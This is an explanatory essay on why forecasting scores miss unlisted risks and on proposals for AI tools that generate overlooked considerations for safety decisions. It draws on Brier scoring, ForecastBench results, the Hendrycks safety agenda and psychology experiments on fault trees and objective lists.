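# Brainstorming and consideration-generation tools for ML safety, and how they differ from forecasting

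## What forecasting measures and what it leaves out

People who work on machine learning safety have to plan for accidents and misuse that have not happened yet. Forecasting helps them by putting a probability on an event that somebody has already described. Consideration generation here means any method of producing new considerations. A consideration is a possible event, cause, affected group, option or argument that would change a decision or a risk estimate if someone took it into account. Examples of these methods include group brainstorming, premortems (in which a team assumes its plan has failed and lists the reasons), and using language models to list risks.

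A 2021 research agenda for machine-learning safety called for better forecasting and for tools that help people brainstorm and generate considerations. Forecasting has had a standard score since 1950, and looking at how that score works is the easiest way to see the gap that the other tools are meant to fill.

### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question has a fixed set of answers, often just yes and no, and a date by which somebody will settle it. The written rules for settling it are its resolution criteria. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, calls these criteria "the backbone of any forecasting question" in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Question writers have to define their terms, name a data source, plan for the source disappearing, and anticipate borderline cases. They also set the dates when forecasting opens, when it closes, and when the answer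 should be clear.

Metaculus's rulebook includes a test, credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if a question's criteria came true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" has trouble passing because nobody has said how to tell one type of AI goal from another. Metaculus advises question writers to break such a question into several narrow ones that somebody can check. This is sensible advice, but it means that a worry nobody can yet state precisely reaches forecasters only as narrow questions, which somebody has to think of first.

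One example of a forecasting question is Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), which covered attacks before 1 January 2025 in which a large language model played an important part. It opened in September 2023 and closed on 31 December 2024. The 132 forecasters gave such an attack a combined probability of 0.4%, and the question resolved No.

### The Brier score

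The usual way to score such forecasts comes from weather prediction. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between each forecast and what happened, then averaging. For yes-or-no questions, let p be the probability given to yes, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over n questions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

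Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Here is the sum for the cyberattack question and two invented ones:

| Question | p | o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattack using a language model before 2025 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.000016 |
| A named company releases its next model by June | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
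| A named regulator fines that company by December | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Mean | | | 0.083 |

Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every answer, "no" as well as "yes", so scores for two-answer questions run from 0 to 2, exactly double these figures. Ten actual rain forecasts in the paper scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

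Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a score of 0.21 (on the 0-to-1 scale) by stating 30%, and worse scores of 0.25 by stating 50% and 0.30 by stating zero. Over many questions, forecasters therefore score better if they are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise at every other level. They also score better if they can move towards 0% or 100% when they have grounds to.

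The n in the Brier score counts only the questions that someone wrote. An event that no question covers adds no term to the sum, so it cannot affect the score. Brier required the answers to be exhaustive, but only within each question. For example, "rain" and "no rain" cover every possible answer about rain. If a dam breaks upstream on a dry day, the rain forecaster's score does not change. Brier reported in 1950 that one of the main arguments against scoring forecasts was that the best-scoring ones might not be the most useful.

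### A cause that is not on the list

In an invented example, a company is about to put an AI system into service. Its forecaster lists three possible causes of a serious accident in the first year, which are mutually exclusive: an attack by a hostile user (10%), a faulty update (5%) and an operator who misreads the output (2%). Nobody has written down a fourth cause, which has a probability of 8%. The system exchanges messages with a supplier's AI system, and the two can push each other into a runaway loop of orders.

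Suppose that across a thousand such companies, hostile users cause 100 accidents, updates 50 and operators 20, exactly as the forecaster said. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated on the listed causes. But runaway loops, which weren't on the list, cause another 80 accidents. The listed risks add up to 17%, while the true chance of an accident is 25%, and nearly a third of the accidents come from a cause that had no forecast.

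The score does not reflect this. The forecaster's expected Brier score on the three questions is 0.052, the best anyone can do without knowing which companies will be unlucky. It would still be 0.052 if the runaway loop had a probability of zero or 30%, as long as the three listed probabilities stayed the same.

Written out in full, the total is

P(accident) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N + p_other

where the last term is the catch-all, the entry that stands for every possibility not on the list. (The plain sum works because the causes are mutually exclusive. Where two can occur together, it counts some accidents twice.) Forecasting refines the listed terms. Consideration generation moves possibilities out of the catch-all and gives them a line of their own. If someone at the company thinks of the runaway loop, the list goes from 17% to 25%. The danger itself has not changed at that moment, but the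 engineers can now put a cap on automatic orders.

Much published work on AI risk estimates risks that are already on a list. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covered a study in which experts judged the likelihood and severity of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. They gave 18 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which the study defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage. The five risks in the headline are the highest ranked of those 24, and a ranking of this kind leaves out any risk that was not on the original list.

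### Forecasting the total, or the catch-all itself

Forecasters can address this problem by asking whether AI will cause a given amount of harm by any route, instead of listing the routes. That question covers the runaway loop even if no one has thought of it, and a forecaster in the invented case could say 25% and be right.

Some surveys ask broad questions about harm from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, said 70%, and the general public 35%. Other questions are narrower than they look. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which covers events causing at least 100 deaths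 or $1 billion of damage, stood at 80% with 136 forecasters. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the question's criteria require the AI system to behave unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that a person ordered the AI to cause and those caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system.

Forecasters can also assign a probability to the catch-all, which covers the scenarios nobody has listed. This idea is much older than AI forecasting. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk analysis as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Critics of a large American study of nuclear reactor accidents had objected that a finite list can't cover the infinitely many possible scenarios, so the ones to worry about are those nobody thought of. In reply, Kaplan and Garrick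 conceded the point, added an "other" scenario to the list, and treated its probability as an ordinary question of evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that no scenario of this type has happened so far, since any that had would already be on the list.

The fact that an event has never happened is stronger evidence against it happening soon when the record is longer. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula, puts the chance of a first occurrence next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. That is about 8% after ten years and about 1% after a hundred. The rule assumes that the years are alike, which is a fair approximation for a reactor of settled design but a poor one for AI systems that change from one year to the next.

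Kaplan and Garrick's second reply was that every alternative to building reactors has its own unthought-of scenarios, so the objection cannot favour one choice over another. Every option does have a catch-all for such scenarios, but the catch-alls may differ in size. The objection could still favour an old technology over a new one, because the new one plausibly has a bigger catch-all.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that each of a list of calamities would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. "The unexpected", defined as anything not on their list, ranked third of 16 entries at 21%, behind war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%) and ahead of AI (10%). The entries overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together. Four forecasters gave estimates for "the unexpected", between 15% and 30%. One of them found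 it funny that it ranked so high "despite having really tried to catalog everything". Another was more worried, and wrote that Bayesian reasoning breaks down when the right categories are missing from the set of hypotheses.

The catch-all question also draws fewer forecasters. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, which is about what will have caused a global catastrophe if one occurs, 468 people forecast the question on AI, and the answer stood at 25%. Only 33 people forecast the question on "other risks" (Tamay, 2021), though its answer was not much lower, at 20.6%.

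Subtracting the named risks from the total is a less reliable way to estimate the catch-all than it looks. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post that collects forecasts of catastrophes by 2100, one reader noticed that the total and the sum of the named risks were both about 14%, and asked whether that left much room for an unknown source. Others replied that different people had forecast each question, and that two catastrophes could both happen before 2100, so the named risks didn't have to add up to the total.

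Suppose, though, that the number is exactly right, and the company knows that its risk is 25%, of which 8% is "other". It might delay the launch, buy insurance, or add general protections, such as an off switch, that work against many causes. But it will not cap automatic orders, because "8%, other" doesn't identify orders as a possible cause. Kaplan and Garrick count simple awareness as a safeguard, because a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows it is there. They also mention a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox, put there by someone else. A well-calibrated estimate of mailbox injuries from all causes would not have warned him about the snake.

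Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism from a policy perspective in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They write that a decision-maker learns little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend asking questions that are conditional on what people do, and using forecasts together with scenarios, which someone still has to come up with.

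### Who chooses the questions

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that forecasts of near-term warning signs will help only if the forecasted events are precursors of the disaster. They add that they have no objective way to ensure that people choose those signs well from the vast number of possibilities. They propose making question-writing a separate task, in which forecasters compete to write the best questions and other forecasters judge the questions before any of the events happen.

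In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, the executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former policy adviser at the British Treasury, writes that senior officials "often don't even know which risks they should be looking at". People who build AI forecasting tools have told the director that their users would rather have help finding the right questions than get a probability. This is one person's testimony, partly second-hand, with no count of how many officials said so, and the director's work includes running workshops for such officials. A commenter with more than ten years as an analyst at a small firm agreed that the value lies in finding the worthwhile questions, but added that clients first need a clear sense of their own goals, which many lack. The director still sees a use for probabilities, mainly to show when people in the same room disagree, for example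 by 40 points.

### Three ways to measure new ideas

A method meant to supply missing considerations needs an equivalent of the Brier score. No single measure is equivalent, but three measures each evaluate a different part of how well the method works.

- **The number of distinct ideas**: how many remain after someone has merged the duplicates.
- **Coverage**: the share of a reference list of relevant considerations that the method finds. Experts might draw up the list, or researchers might pool everything that several groups produced.
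- **Later importance**: whether an idea turned out to matter, because the event happened or because somebody changed a decision or a risk estimate on account of it.

These can move in opposite directions. Suppose three teams spend an afternoon on the same AI system, and researchers have a reference list of 20 considerations.

| Team | Distinct ideas | Found on the reference list | Coverage | Ideas that later mattered |
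|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 | 30% | 1 |
| B | 15 | 9 | 45% | 0 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 15% | 2 |

Team A produced many ideas, but many of them were variations on data theft. Team B used a standard checklist much like the one behind the reference list, so it did well on coverage but found nothing the company didn't already have. Team C looks worst on the first two measures, but two of its twelve ideas, including the runaway loop, were on nobody else's list. A crucial consideration, one that would overturn a conclusion rather than just adjust it, can be worth more than fifty sound but minor points.

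Each measure has weaknesses. The count depends on whether the person merging ideas treats "stolen customer records" and "data leak" as one idea or two. It also rewards long lists, but Karger and colleagues note that a good set of questions has to cover the main pathways and still be short enough not to overwhelm the people who use it. Coverage depends on a list that has its own catch-all category, so an idea that is new to everyone, including the people who wrote the list, gets no credit. Later importance is closest to what a safety team wants, but it can take years to observe, and luck affects it, because a serious risk with an 8% chance of happening will not happen 92% of the time. If a team identifies a fault and repairs it before launch, no accident follows to show that the idea was good, and the only evidence is the changed decision.

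## The 2021 proposal for tools that raise considerations

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) called for both kinds of tool. It divides the field's open problems into four groups. Robustness, monitoring and alignment are about the AI system itself: whether it withstands attacks and freak events, whether its operators can spot faults, and whether it pursues the right goals. Systemic safety is about the setting in which people use the system. The tools for decision-makers belong to systemic safety, alongside cyberdefence, and the authors call this part of their agenda speculative.

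### Good machines and bad decisions

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even a reliable AI system is unsafe if the institution that controls it makes poor decisions. They compare it to nuclear weapons, a dependable technology that became especially dangerous during the Cold War, when misunderstandings and political turbulence led to several close calls. They write that the most pivotal decisions come during crises, and that future crises may be just as risky as those of the Cold War as machine learning is built into weapons. They therefore want tools to help political leaders and military command centres handle AI systems in uncertain, fast-moving situations.

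The Cold War comparison shows that people can make bad decisions even with good machines, but it doesn't show what those people lacked. A leader in a crisis may lack a probability estimate or a consideration, but may equally lack time, sleep or a way to reach the other side, which a list of considerations can't provide. Hendrycks and colleagues give no historical case in which a missing consideration nearly started a war.

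The first tool in the proposal is an AI forecaster, which could take in more information than a human forecaster, work faster and be nonpartisan. To test it, researchers could give it only data from before a pivotal historical event and see whether it predicts the event. The proposal includes warnings that leaders might rely on such a tool too much and that having it might encourage them to take more risks.

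The second tool would "identify questions worth asking and crucial factors to consider". "Crucial" here means any important factor, a looser sense than in "crucial consideration" as defined above. Machine learning systems can process huge historical records, so they might suggest possibilities that would otherwise occur only to a person with a long memory and a lot of experience. Hendrycks and colleagues propose no test for this tool. Their paragraph on it cites one earlier work, on software for what-if analysis, while their paragraph on forecasting cites six.

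### One decision, worked through

An invented case shows how each proposed function would work. At two in the morning, a ministry's AI monitoring system reports with 90% confidence that a neighbouring state has broken into the controls of the national power grid. The minister has an hour to decide whether to let a second AI system disable the servers the intrusion is coming from. Both systems are working as their designers intended. A forecasting tool might put the chance of a blackout by morning at 15%, and the chance that the neighbour retaliates if the servers are disabled at 60%. A tool for raising considerations might add the following.

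| Proposed function | What the minister might learn |
|---|---|
| Questions worth asking | Who else uses those servers? |
| New sources of risk | The neighbour's automatic defences may answer the strike before anyone there has seen it |
| Actions that reduce risk | Telephone the neighbour's duty officer first |
| Prior scenarios | In a similar intrusion four years ago, the culprits were criminals renting servers in the neighbouring state |
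| Base rates | Of the last 40 alerts at this level of confidence, 28 named the right culprit |
| Stakeholders | A hospital group in a third country keeps patient records on the same servers |
| Metrics | Judge the response by hours of power lost, not by servers disabled |
| Options | Strike, wait for more evidence, or run the substations by hand |
| Alternatives | Instead of striking, disconnect the grid's controls from the internet |
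| Trade-offs | Running the substations by hand shuts the intruder out, but takes engineers away from storm repairs |

Some of these considerations are easy to look up. Anyone with the records can check that the base rate is 28 out of 40, or 70%, so the minister should trust the alert less than its stated 90%. The hospital and the neighbour's automatic defences are harder because someone has to think of them, and nobody in the room will notice if the tool leaves them out.

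The two tools overlap, because forecasters need considerations too. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four authors, later taught forecasting, and an automatically generated summary of *Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course lecture notes* lists the steps as forming a worldview, generating considerations, and combining them into a probability distribution. But even an excellent forecaster of retaliation could ignore the hospital's patient records, because they hardly affect the chance that the neighbour retaliates.

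### The 2022 restatement and the course

The proposal reappeared in 2022 in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by Hendrycks. The 2021 paper was for academics, and its authors thought many of them would not be receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post covers much of the same ground but discusses that risk openly. It describes leaders who have to decide extremely quickly and on gut feeling while passions are inflamed, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to the post, AI systems could eventually forecast geopolitical events better than any human and help brainstorm considerations that might be crucial to a leader's decision. They could also find inconsistencies in the leader's thinking, a use that the 2021 paper did not include.

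The post rates each research area with up to three dots. It lists the tools for leaders under "ML for Improving Epistemics", where epistemics means how people form beliefs and how well they do so.

| | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2 of 3 | Useful, but solves no fundamental problem in AI safety on its own |
| Neglectedness | 3 of 3 | Few people care about superforecasting, and fewer about machine learning for it |
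| Tractability | 2 of 3 | An application of machine learning, but fairly far beyond the models of the time |

These ratings cover both brainstorming and forecasting, but the reason given for the neglectedness score mentions only forecasting. The only current research listed is a project to build forecasting benchmarks.

The post also lists three criticisms of forecasting, which its authors don't necessarily share. The first is that prediction is the essence of intelligence, so better forecasting may be hard to separate from more capable AI in general. The second is that a benchmark would need decades of historical data to measure how well a system predicts rare extreme events. The third comes from Nassim Taleb's *Antifragile*, which argues that relying on forecasts leaves people more exposed to extreme events and gives them a false sense of security.

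Taleb's criticism can be read as an argument for the brainstorming half, since extreme events are often ones nobody had listed. But a list of considerations can also give false security. A minister who has read ten sensible points from a machine may stop looking for others, and may be less worried than a minister who knows they have no list.

Hendrycks also made a course, Introduction to ML Safety, at the Center for AI Safety. Its lecture on decision-making has two topic labels, "forecasting" and "brainstorming". *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* gives only forecasting as an example when it describes the lecture. A participant's notes, *Summary of ML Safety Course*, mention human errors in the missile crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, then the possibility that algorithms could make good forecasts, but don't mention brainstorming. These accounts show that people picked out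 forecasting when they described the lecture in a sentence or two, but they are weak evidence about how much time it gave to brainstorming.

### Forecasting gets its scoreboard

The forecasting half progressed quickly. In 2022, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, by Zou, Xiao, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and colleagues, introduced the Autocast benchmark. One of the paper's experiments compared the calibration of its models with that of human crowds on questions that had already resolved.

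Testing models on old questions, as the 2021 agenda had suggested, proved awkward because a model may have seen the answer in training or may find it in a news article updated after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, casts doubt on papers that claim from such tests that language models beat superforecasters, partly because many of those papers report such leaks. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the problem by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, some of the questions come from prediction markets and others are generated automatically from databases of, for example, economic statistics or armed conflicts.

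In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

They did so slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Most such systems are general-purpose models inside a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process (Alexander 2026,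 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so this comparison uses a statistical extrapolation to account for the time since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed record of human performance. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found a different weakness. Forecasters on ForecastBench receive the current market price with each market question, and by August 2026, 442 of them had done worse than they would have by copying it, while none had clearly beaten it. The questions resolved so far also lean towards the shortest time horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points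 out, so the scores are little evidence of skill at forecasting distant risks.

Each season, Metaculus runs a contest between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, so the human baseline is not fixed. The results below come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

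| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. So by December 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as teams of expert humans, though a few individual humans still did better than the AI systems.

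### Why there is no answer key for a missing consideration

Evaluators can score a forecast against the outcome once the question resolves. To measure a consideration-generation tool's coverage, they need a reference list of considerations, but anyone who had a complete list for a live decision would not need the tool. To measure how important a consideration later proved, they would have to know what the decision-maker would have done without the tool.

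The lack of an answer key makes the tool harder to build as well as to test. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, contrasts forecasting with conceptual work. Accuracy is a fairly straightforward signal in forecasting, but in conceptual work it is hard to tell whether an idea is "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying". Forethought expects tools to reach a certain level of usefulness without a solution to this problem, because general models already make sensible judgements. The problem becomes serious when developers try to make a tool very good by training it on people's approval. If ministers give high marks to points that sound shrewd, the tool will learn to produce such points, and the ministers and developers may not be able to tell whether the points are actually shrewd.

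Researchers could test a tool by giving it the facts that were available before an old crisis and checking whether it raises the consideration that later proved decisive. The 2021 agenda proposed the same test for forecasting, and both uses carry the risk that information about what happened later leaks into the tool. The test also needs a limit on the length of the tool's list. Suppose it covers ten old crises, each with one decisive consideration. Tool A lists 200 points per crisis and finds nine of the ten decisive considerations, while Tool B lists ten points per crisis and finds five. A minister with an hour to spare would have 18 seconds for each of A's points and six minutes for each of B's, so A might be less useful in practice despite its higher score. The test also gives no credit for considerations that historians have missed.

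Forecasting scores can also give some indirect credit for raising good considerations. Cassi AI's system generates some considerations itself, as sub-questions, before it searches for information, and a good sub-question should improve the final probability. But the scores only reward considerations that bear on a question somebody has already written.

Neither the 2021 agenda nor the 2022 post proposed a benchmark for raising considerations. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) called for benchmarks of forecasting "or other ambitious epistemic assistance", but both projects it named as already under way were about forecasting. Researchers have since tested language models as idea generators, where they must rely on human judgement because there is no answer key.

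### What came later: pilots and sketches

The closest thing to the second tool in that 2024 essay is what its author, Lukas Finnveden, calls "ambitious epistemic assistance", meaning AI systems that do a large share of the work of understanding a problem, such as threat modelling (working out how harm could come about) or policy analysis. A program that only automates reviews of medical trials would not count, because it would do little to speed up strategic thinking overall. Finnveden's earlier list, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), included an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions.

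Hendrycks and colleagues had political leaders and command centres in mind as users, while Finnveden expected governments to be harder to work with and leaned, without much confidence, towards developing the tools elsewhere first. Finnveden saw staff at AI companies as promising early users, since their decisions would matter and they would have the best models. The projects Finnveden worked out in most detail were again mostly about forecasting, such as getting AI systems to write and resolve questions automatically.

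Forethought's *Design sketches* (February 2026) includes a fuller design for the second tool. It describes three possible technologies: instant forecasts, "scenario planning on tap", and automatic analysis of public information about what powerful people and organisations are doing. In the scenario planner, a user describes a situation and a possible action. The system identifies the main actors and forces, then simulates what could happen next hundreds of times. Language models generate each actor's decisions, and a "game master" model determines their effects. The system then reports the common outcomes, the turning points, and any unlikely scenarios with severe effects.

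In the power-grid case, such a planner might well discover that the neighbour's automatic defences could strike back. It would be less likely to find the hospital unless it had included hospitals among the actors at the start. Hundreds of runs with the same actors would explore the listed possibilities thoroughly but leave the catch-all for unlisted ones unchanged. Forethought also warns that any bias in the game master would carry into everything that follows. It expects slower and noisier feedback than in forecasting, since nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then. Comparisons with past events or expert opinion would help, but would not settle whether a scenario captures something real or is just a coherent story. Forethought still thinks a basic version is achievable now and could be useful without strong validation, because the purpose of scenario planning has always been to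 broaden people's thinking.

Forethought has sketched other tools that overlap with the 2021 list. One would brief people on the relevant facts before a decision. Another, a "guardian angel", would run in the background and warn people who are about to do something they might regret. Unlike the 2021 proposal, Forethought does not assume that the person receiving the advice means well. It warns that tools for strategic awareness could help people scheme, or let those who can pay for the most computing power outmanoeuvre everyone else.

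In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation advertised a 12-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000, for people to work on pilot tools for coordination and epistemics. Forethought writes that people could already build a number of very useful epistemic tools with current models but haven't done so. Forecasting has companies, public contests and several years of scores, while most work on tools that raise considerations is still at the stage of pilots and sketches.

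### Do such tools just speed up AI?

One objection to the programme is that a machine that forecasts well and raises good considerations is a more capable machine, so safety researchers who build one are doing the AI companies' work for them. Hendrycks took this seriously enough to call the area tentative in the 2022 post, and to say that people should discourage the work if it appeared to feed into general capabilities. The post argues that forecasting skill has little to do with general intelligence, and that most of the work is engineering on top of existing models. One participant in the ML Safety course, an oil and gas engineer with no work experience in machine learning, was unconvinced, and wrote in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* that better-calibrated models seem to be more powerful because they make better forecasts.

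Finnveden's 2024 essay, published by Forethought, gives a more careful answer. It separates understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy and strategy, from building new technology, which includes coding, biology and AI research. Building usually gets faster feedback, uses more precise mathematics, splits more easily into specialised parts and involves less politics, though Finnveden notes exceptions to all four differences. Methods that help with one may therefore help less with the other. Finnveden suspects that it is good for understanding to advance before building does, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, but is not confident of this.

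Since then, general AI progress seems to have helped forecasting more than the reverse. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, doubted in 2025 that language models were suited to forecasting. He reversed that view in August 2026 in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), pointing out that models now solve important open problems in mathematics and keep improving with more computing power. A scaffold around somebody else's model adds little to what AI companies can already do, and the next general model may make it obsolete. Finnveden expected many short-term improvements to stop mattering within a couple of years for this reason. Forethought replies that if AI progress is fast, the order in which capabilities arrive could matter a great deal, so getting a useful tool even slightly sooner may be worthwhile.

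The objection is stronger against the brainstorming half. To build a tool that is very good at raising considerations, developers would have to find a way to train models on tasks that have no answer key. A method that worked for a minister's crisis decisions would probably also help a model choose promising experiments in AI research. The 2022 post lists reasoning and research among the capabilities that this line of work should avoid speeding up. Prompting an existing model with checklists and old cases carries little risk of speeding them up, but it limits the tool to considerations that the model can generate.

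## Experiments on what people leave out of lists

There is no answer key for a tool that raises missing considerations, but psychologists who study how people make lists have found ways to construct one. They can remove some items from a fairly complete list and see whether anyone notices. They can also pool many people's ideas and count how much of the pool each person found. In these experiments, people overlooked much more than they realized.

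### The car that would not start

The best-known of these experiments is in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978; reprinted 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how the researchers used one to ask college students why a car might fail to start.

The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "All Other Problems". Some students saw a shorter tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and others saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned everybody that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Each student then divided 100 starting failures among the branches on the page.

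A student who noticed that the ignition system was missing would have put ignition failures under "other". The last column below shows how large "other" should have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree. For the first short tree, it is the 7.8% they gave to "other" plus the 19.5% they gave to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition and 5.1% to mischief.

| Group | People | Put under "other" | Should have put |
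|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing probability went to the causes still listed. The battery's share rose from 26% on the full tree to 43% on the first short one. The experiment shows that similar people gave very different answers depending on which causes the tree listed. It doesn't show that anyone was wrong about cars, because it compared people's guesses only with other people's guesses and not with repair records.

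The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics may have done slightly better than that description suggests. On the same short tree, they moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", compared with 16% for the students. But there were so few mechanics that the difference could be due to chance, and more than half of their missing probability still did not go to "other".

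In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower total probability that the car would fail to start. This casts doubt on the idea that forecasters can avoid the problem of unlisted causes by estimating the total risk, because a short list may lead them to underestimate the total too.

### Why "other" stays too small

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A corroded battery cable might count as a battery problem or a starting problem, so a person whose tree has no starting branch may file it under "battery" rather than "other". The third is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, which would make a low estimate for "other"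 fairly sensible.

Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and separately watched people list causes and sort them into categories. They concluded that availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity adds to the problem when a fault tree's designers can't remove it. They couldn't attribute any of the error to credibility, although people had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like.

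The right fix depends on why people overlook the missing causes. If they simply trust the author of the list, a warning that the list is incomplete might be enough, but such a warning didn't help the students much. If the missing causes don't come to mind, somebody has to supply them or make people search for them.

A separate research programme at the University of Oklahoma supports the same conclusion. In one experiment summarised in *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980), students estimated the probability that the truth lay in a given set of hypotheses rather than in the catch-all. They were overconfident in the given set, but less so if the researchers first asked them to write down what might be in the catch-all or showed them examples of its contents.

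### Objectives that people forget they have

Students perhaps unsurprisingly forget about ignition systems, but people should know more about what they want from a decision. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested this by asking business students to list every objective that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme or a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already written down.

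| Average per person | 62 MBA students, choice of school | 70 executive MBA students, choice of school | 28 MBA students, choice of internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant objectives on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

So the students missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant, including some they considered important. In the first study, 71% of participants had left out at least one of the five objectives they then ranked highest, and 10% had left out the most important one. In the second study, participants ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of unaided, and 35% had left out their most important objective.

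The internship study is the hardest to explain away because the students were choosing an internship at the time. They had a week to think, got a reminder halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people. On a nine-point importance scale, they rated the objectives they had listed 7.4 on average and those they had missed 6.8.

One worry about this method is that a list can make an objective, such as "Allows me to meet interesting people", seem relevant just by including it. Bond and colleagues checked for indiscriminate approval by adding an extra objective, mentoring other employees, to the rating stage. It scored only 2.9, which is some reassurance, but it was a single item and a dull one to an intern. The matching stage had a bias in the other direction, because students were generous when matching their own objectives to those on the list. One counted "provides an enjoyable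 environment" as the same objective as making good networking contacts, which made that student's own list look more complete than it was.

Laziness does not seem to be the cause either. If it were, we would expect the students who wrote the shortest lists to recognise the most new objectives afterwards, but they did not.

### Two or three good ideas out of 25

The Oklahoma researchers measured the same shortfall in lists of explanations and actions. In one experiment, mechanics from the university's motor pool and undergraduates who knew something about cars read descriptions of a malfunctioning car and thought aloud about the cause. The undergraduates produced an average of 3.43 hypotheses per problem and the mechanics 3.36. Pooling everyone's answers and discarding the illogical ones gave 17.8 hypotheses per problem, so a typical person found about 19% of the pool. Adding a statistical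 estimate of the hypotheses the whole group missed raised the total to 21.5.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the mechanics' hypotheses were better than the undergraduates', and quality is where one would expect experience to matter. Both groups were far too confident that their lists contained the answer. Gettys and colleagues assigned everyone's stated probabilities to the hypotheses in the pool, and the total was 5.04 when it should have been 1.

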